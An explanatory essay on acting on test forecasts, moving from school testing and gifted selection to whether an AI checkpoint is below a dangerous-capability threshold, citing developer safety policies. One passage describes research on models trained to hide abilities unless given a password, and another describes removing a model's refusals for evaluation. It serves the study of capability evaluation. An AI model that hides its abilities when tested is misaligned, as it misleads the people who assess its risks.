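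The costs in step 5 determine how likely an outcome must be before it is worth acting on. Suppose a school can give extra lessons to children who may fail. Let F be the cost of teaching a child who would have passed anyway, and M the net loss from not teaching a child who would have failed. The lessons are worth giving when the probability of failure is above

F ÷ (F + M)

If M is four times F, the school should act at any probability above 20%. If M is 99 times F, it should act at any probability above 1%. But M includes only harm that the lessons would prevent. If the lessons don't work, M is zero or less, and the school has no reason to give them, however accurate the forecast is.

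### What a failed attempt to raise a score proves

Suppose a developer gives a model 60 independent attempts to break into a simulated computer network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. This equals 5% when p is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 5%. With n failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

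The true rate may be zero, but a 5% bound is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. At a 5% success rate, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success 64% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the developer made six attempts on each of only ten networks, and the model either always or never succeeds on a given network, the sixty attempts count as only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

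Even with 60 independent trials, the bound applies only to the method the developer tried. If every attempt used the same prompt and harness, the bound doesn't cover a fine-tuned copy with better tools. Similarly, if none of 60 struggling readers reaches the average after a term of weekly tutoring, that tutoring probably brings fewer than 5% of such children up to it, but two years of daily lessons might do much better.

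A failure can have at least three explanations: the sample was too small, the intervention was too weak, or there is a real limit.

The margin of error shows whether the sample was too small. If a trial gives an IQ-style test to two groups of 20 children, the difference between the groups has a margin of about 9 points either way, so a result of zero is compatible with a gain of 9 points. With 500 children in each group, the margin is about 2 points, and a result of zero would rule out a 9-point gain.

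Even a large trial can test a weak intervention. Researchers should check whether the children attended the lessons and learned what the tutors taught. If they didn't, the trial shows that this programme failed in practice, but it doesn't show that better teaching would fail.

Researchers can test a method for bringing out hidden abilities on an AI model that they know has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning the models on a few good demonstrations without the password was often enough to bring the ability back. If a method passes a check like this and then finds nothing in a new model, that is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. It still isn't conclusive, because the new model's ability may be harder to bring out than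 one that researchers hid on purpose.

A real limit becomes plausible when several strong methods that are known to work elsewhere leave scores at about the same level in large samples, and more effort makes no difference. Even then, the evidence covers only the methods people have thought of so far.

The claim that a score is fixed means that no change in conditions would raise it, so one success can refute it. Many failures cannot prove it, because they rule out some methods and make similar ones less promising but leave others untested.

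However, the success has to be genuine. Scores can also rise because of regression to the mean, coaching on the test questions or a leaked answer. If researchers test 60 useless programmes and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, about three will appear to work. Repeating the promising ones with new participants would expose most of these errors. Even a genuine success shows only that a score can rise, not that the gain would last or that most children would benefit.

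### When acting on a forecast changes the result

People who know a forecast may behave in ways that make it come true. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson (1968) tested this in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. They randomly picked about a fifth of the pupils at a Californian elementary school and told teachers that a test had identified these pupils as about to make unusual intellectual progress. Eight months later those pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the others 8.4.

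The difference was about 15 points in first grade and 10 in second, and small and inconsistent after that. But the first-grade result depended on only seven of the children Rosenthal and Jacobson had named. The psychologist Robert Thorndike also pointed out that the test gave absurd results at these ages, including an average reasoning IQ of 31 for one class.

Later research found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*. False information about pupils had a noticeable effect on their IQ scores when teachers had known them for two weeks or less, and almost none when teachers had known them longer. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) concluded in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that such effects are real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict achievement mainly because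 they are accurate. The Pygmalion study gave teachers only favorable information, so it is also weak evidence about what happens when a test labels a child as slow.

*Ability grouping*, which places children in classes by their scores, changes their classmates and lessons as well as what is expected of them. If the lower class gets an easier curriculum and a weaker teacher, the gap between the classes may grow and seem to confirm the original test.

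Placing pupils in classes by their early scores does not always make the forecast come true. *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer, 2011) reports an experiment in 121 Kenyan primary schools that had each received money for an extra first-grade teacher. About half of the schools divided pupils into a higher and a lower class by their early scores, and the rest divided them at random. After 18 months, pupils in the schools that grouped by score were 0.14 SD ahead on average, and pupils in the lower classes had gained too. Children who had just missed the higher class did about as well as those who had just got in, so placement did not make the forecast come true for them. But the researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, and a school that gives its best teachers to the higher class could get a different result.

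Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. Outcomes in their theory depend on which forecasting rule people use, whereas ordinary forecasting theory treats them as given. A rule is *performatively stable* if it is the best available rule for the outcomes its own use produces. They proved that repeatedly refitting a rule to new results leads to a stable one if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and outcomes do not react too strongly to the forecasts.

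For example, suppose a group of children would average 92 at twelve if their teachers expected 100. For each point by which the forecast is below 100, the teachers make slightly less effort and the children lose a quarter of a point:

average result = 92 − 0.25 × (100 − forecast)

A forecast of 92 leads to a result of 90. If the school corrects its forecast to 90, the result falls to 89.5, and further corrections bring both numbers to about 89.3. The forecast is then exactly right on average, but the children score 2.7 points lower than the 92 they would have scored with a forecast of 100, which would have been 8 points too high.

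Feedback can also make a good forecast look bad. If the teachers gave *more* help to children with low forecasts, by the same amount, a forecast of 92 would lead to a result of 94. A school might then conclude that the test's forecasts were too low and stop using it, which would also end the extra help.

Comparing forecasts with results can't separate the effects of the forecasts themselves from the accuracy of the original test. To measure those effects, a school could show teachers the forecasts for a random half of the children and withhold the rest. A difference in results between the two groups would suggest that showing teachers the forecasts affected how the children did. Developers of AI models face a simpler version of this problem. If they drop every checkpoint that scores badly, they never find out whether any would have recovered.

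### Choosing four-year-olds for a gifted programme

Suppose a school has 100 places in a gifted programme for 1,000 four-year-olds. The programme lasts until they are twelve, and the school wants the children who will be in the top tenth at that age, so it has to forecast their rank. By then, the children will have started school, some will have moved house, and 100 will have gone through the programme.

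Ordinary schooling and moves are well represented in the studies pooled by Breit and colleagues, but the gifted programme is not. The curve from those studies gives a correlation of about .6 between scores at four and twelve. If that correlation holds even with the programme, only about 39 of the 100 highest scorers at four will be in the top 100 at twelve. The school would give the other 61 places to children who don't stay in the top 100, and miss 61 who end up in it. If it selected children at eight instead, it would pick just over half of the eventual top 100.

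The table shows what the forecast means for individual children, on a test with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. The top tenth of scores begins at about 119.

| Score at four | Forecast at twelve | Chance of being in the top tenth at twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 109 | 20% |
| 120 | 112 | 27% |
| 130 | 118 | 46% |
| 140 | 124 | 66% |

If wasting a place and missing a suitable child are equally bad, the school should admit only children with at least a 50% chance of being suitable. That requires a score of about 132, which only about 17 of the 1,000 children will reach. If missing a suitable child is four times as bad as wasting a place, the cut-off falls to about 115, and around 155 children qualify. The same test could therefore lead to a very small programme or a fairly large one, depending on how bad the school judges each mistake to be.

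The school also needs to know whether the programme would help these children more than other children. *Is Gifted Education a Bright Idea?* (Bui, Craig and Imberman, 2014) compared pupils just above and just below the eligibility cut-off for gifted programmes in a large American school district. It found no clear gain in achievement for those who qualified. The pupils were well beyond preschool age, and the comparison provides little evidence about children far above the cut-off, but it is a reason not to assume that a place is valuable.

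The school could check this itself by giving 60 places to the highest scorers and drawing lots for the other 40 among the next 120 children. Comparing the 40 winners with the 80 losers would give a margin of error of nearly 6 IQ-style points, so one year's intake could detect only a large benefit. Combining three intakes would reduce the margin to a little over 3 points.

A high overall score at four does not show that a child will remain especially good at mathematics, so a school choosing children for one strength like this needs different evidence. Breit and colleagues distinguish the stability of a child's rank from the stability of her profile, meaning which of her abilities are strongest. They cite tentative evidence that profiles are moderately stable among high-ability children.

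On this evidence, the school should not fix its choice for eight years. It can offer places for one year, retest everyone, and keep some places open for newcomers. The retest should avoid material taught only in the programme. Otherwise the children chosen at age four will have an advantage at every later selection, which will make the first forecast look more accurate than it was. From about age eight, the school could reasonably offer places for two years at a time.

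### Treating an early checkpoint as below a danger threshold

Suppose a developer tests a mid-training checkpoint of a model on 60 simulated cyberattacks, and the checkpoint completes none. The developer wants to treat the model as below a *dangerous-capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger protection.

The forecast concerns the upper limit of what the finished model can do, including whether a determined attacker could get dangerous help from it. Asking the current checkpoint for that help in one particular way doesn't settle this. Before release, the developer will continue pre-training, add post-training and probably connect the model to better tools, and results from older models may not cover these changes. The checkpoint's score may also not show how much room for improvement is left. In *No Second Run*, results after light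 fine-tuning kept rising when the base score had nearly stopped rising.

The experimental check is to copy the checkpoint, fine-tune the copy on relevant tasks, remove its tendency to refuse, and test it with the best harness (supporting software) available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires much of this for models that are close to release. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest capability settings and with the best available harness. If it plans to release the model's parameters, it should also test fine-tuned versions, because attackers could fine-tune the model too. But OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities.

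OpenAI's rules require it to retest a model after changes such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its parameters, or adding significant new features, if the change means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. An incremental update or a *distilled* model (a smaller one trained on a larger one's outputs) also needs testing if its capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI says it will reassess its tests as methods of drawing out capabilities improve. It can also test a checkpoint during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

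A footnote weakens these rules. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach its "High" threshold, fine-tuned and distilled versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. This is sensible for a model far below the threshold, because fully testing every small update would be expensive. It is riskier for a model just below the threshold, because developers may have no reason to suspect a significant increase until they test for one.

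Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with every release. Each report includes test results for all its publicly deployed models and for internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

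Unlike OpenAI's list of events, a regular schedule limits how long an outdated assessment can stay in use. But three months is a long time in AI development, and the rule for earlier publication again depends on the developer noticing a significant increase. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment without stronger safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That condition makes sense only if someone can estimate how much further training and better tools could add to those capabilities.

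Anthropic has found this difficult. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, kept on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. It had also meant to keep a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but with its methods it could not predict confidently whether a test provided one. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to change between them. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence.

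*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies address how often to test, but only seven whose policies address how to draw out a model's full capability. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. This works only if the interval between tests is shorter than the time a model needs to improve from its last tested level to the critical one.

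That time can be short. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described tests from the previous few days of Astra, which was then unreleased. Based on the results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out capabilities at "Critical", its highest level. Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 rules may not last. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter sequence in which the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

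The costs of error are very unequal in this decision. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and delay a product, while a missed capability could help someone carry out a serious attack. If the second error is 99 times as costly, the developer should keep the safeguards unless it is more than 99% sure that the model will stay below the threshold. Sixty failures with one harness come nowhere near that. (The 5% from the rule of three is a bound on the success rate per attempt, not the probability that the model is dangerous.)

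The developer can therefore continue training under its existing safeguards, but can't use the result to classify the finished model as safe. Before training resumes, it should schedule the next test for a fixed date or after a fixed amount of additional computing power, whichever comes first. It should test earlier if a new post-training method, a better harness or new tools become available. Each test should cover both the checkpoint and a fine-tuned copy. If either completes an attack, and the success isn't due to leaked answers or a faulty simulation, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability. It should then strengthen the safeguards while it measures how often the model succeeds.
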